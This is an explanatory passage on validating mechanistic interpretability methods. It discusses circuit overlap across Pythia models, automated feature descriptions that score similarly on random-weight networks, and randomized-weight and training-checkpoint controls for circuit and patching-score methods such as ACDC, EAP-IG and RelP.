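Two circuits with low overlap can still describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models for copying a token from earlier in a prompt. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data.

The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most kinds of token recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their tests, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules and confirmed by direct intervention that the rules used different components. The tests detected this difference, so the tests can find separate mechanisms where they exist.

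The EAP-IG and RelP circuits with an overlap of 0.23 might therefore be partly interchangeable. A researcher could test whether adding the edges found by one method improves the other's circuit. Even if the circuits are interchangeable, that would not make the individual scores right, because each component still has one exact effect for a given patch.

### Networks with random weights

Random networks are a stronger test of whether an explanation reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe the text that activated each feature, then use the description to judge which marked tokens activated that feature.

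In many settings, especially in larger models, the feature descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token appeared, the descriptions' scores fell almost to chance. The features in random networks therefore probably come from patterns in the text that remain after a random network processes it.

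The range of tokens that features responded to was better at distinguishing trained networks from random ones. Features in random networks usually responded to one token or a few, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. A readable description is therefore weak evidence that a feature in a circuit represents something the model learned.

Other feature searches do better on this test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features directly in the models' activations, without an autoencoder. None passed the paper's threshold in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in a random version of Mistral 7B.

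*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, contains the closest match to the image test for circuits. The researchers shuffled weights within the attention layers and biases within the MLPs, which disrupted the model's behaviour but kept the average size of its activations about the same. A search that still finds a working circuit after this shuffling would probably also report spurious components in a normal model. The researchers reported that their search algorithms performed worse on the shuffled networks, as they should.

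*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study that seemed to find social emotions in a dead fish. It recommends running the same analysis on a trained network and on randomized copies, then testing whether the trained network's result differs from the results for the copies. It also cites *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) for finding many incompatible explanations of toy networks, including random networks.

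The paper suggests partly trained models as another control. Li and Subramani extracted circuits from OLMo-2-1B at different stages of its training. The same components recurred across prompts most consistently early in training, although the model's accuracy was near chance for most of training. A consistent circuit is therefore not evidence that the model can do the task.

Random circuits inside a trained model are a weaker control because almost any sensible method should beat them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that published circuits did not strictly meet the paper's ideal criteria but were far from random subnetworks.

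### Image tests for patching estimates

The weight test also applies directly to scores for input tokens. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) randomized a BERT text classifier layer by layer. The integrated gradients scores looked arbitrary from the first randomized layer onward.

For heads and neurons, the test needs a change because the patch difference can make a ranking look stable. In this invented example, only the layers after the three components have random weights:

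| Component | Patch difference | Trained multiplier | Random multiplier | Trained score | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| B | 1 | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.15 |

The order by absolute score is A, B, C in both cases, but the order by signed score reverses. A fair test should therefore compare signed scores or the multipliers themselves. It should also include a ranking by the size of the patch difference alone as a baseline, like the edge detector in the image tests. If EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks highly mostly because their outputs are large, this baseline would rank them highly too.

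The label test is harder to adapt, because a language model learns from text instead of separate labels, and retraining a large one is expensive. As a rough substitute, researchers could use an early training checkpoint or a model fine-tuned on random labels.

Sixt and colleagues' convergence test needs little change, and RelP and GIM will probably pass it because both keep negative contributions.

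There is no known weight-randomization, label-randomization or convergence test of RelP or GIM, though one may exist. The two methods' circuit scores and correlations with exact effects don't replace such a test, because those results come from trained models.

Unlike randomization, exact patching shows whether scores have the right signs and sizes, and how much they should change when a layer is randomized. But it can't show whether an effect comes from something the model learned, because the components of a random network also affect its output, and an accurate method would report those effects correctly. A researcher who claims to have found a learned mechanism therefore needs a randomized control even when every score comes from exact patching.
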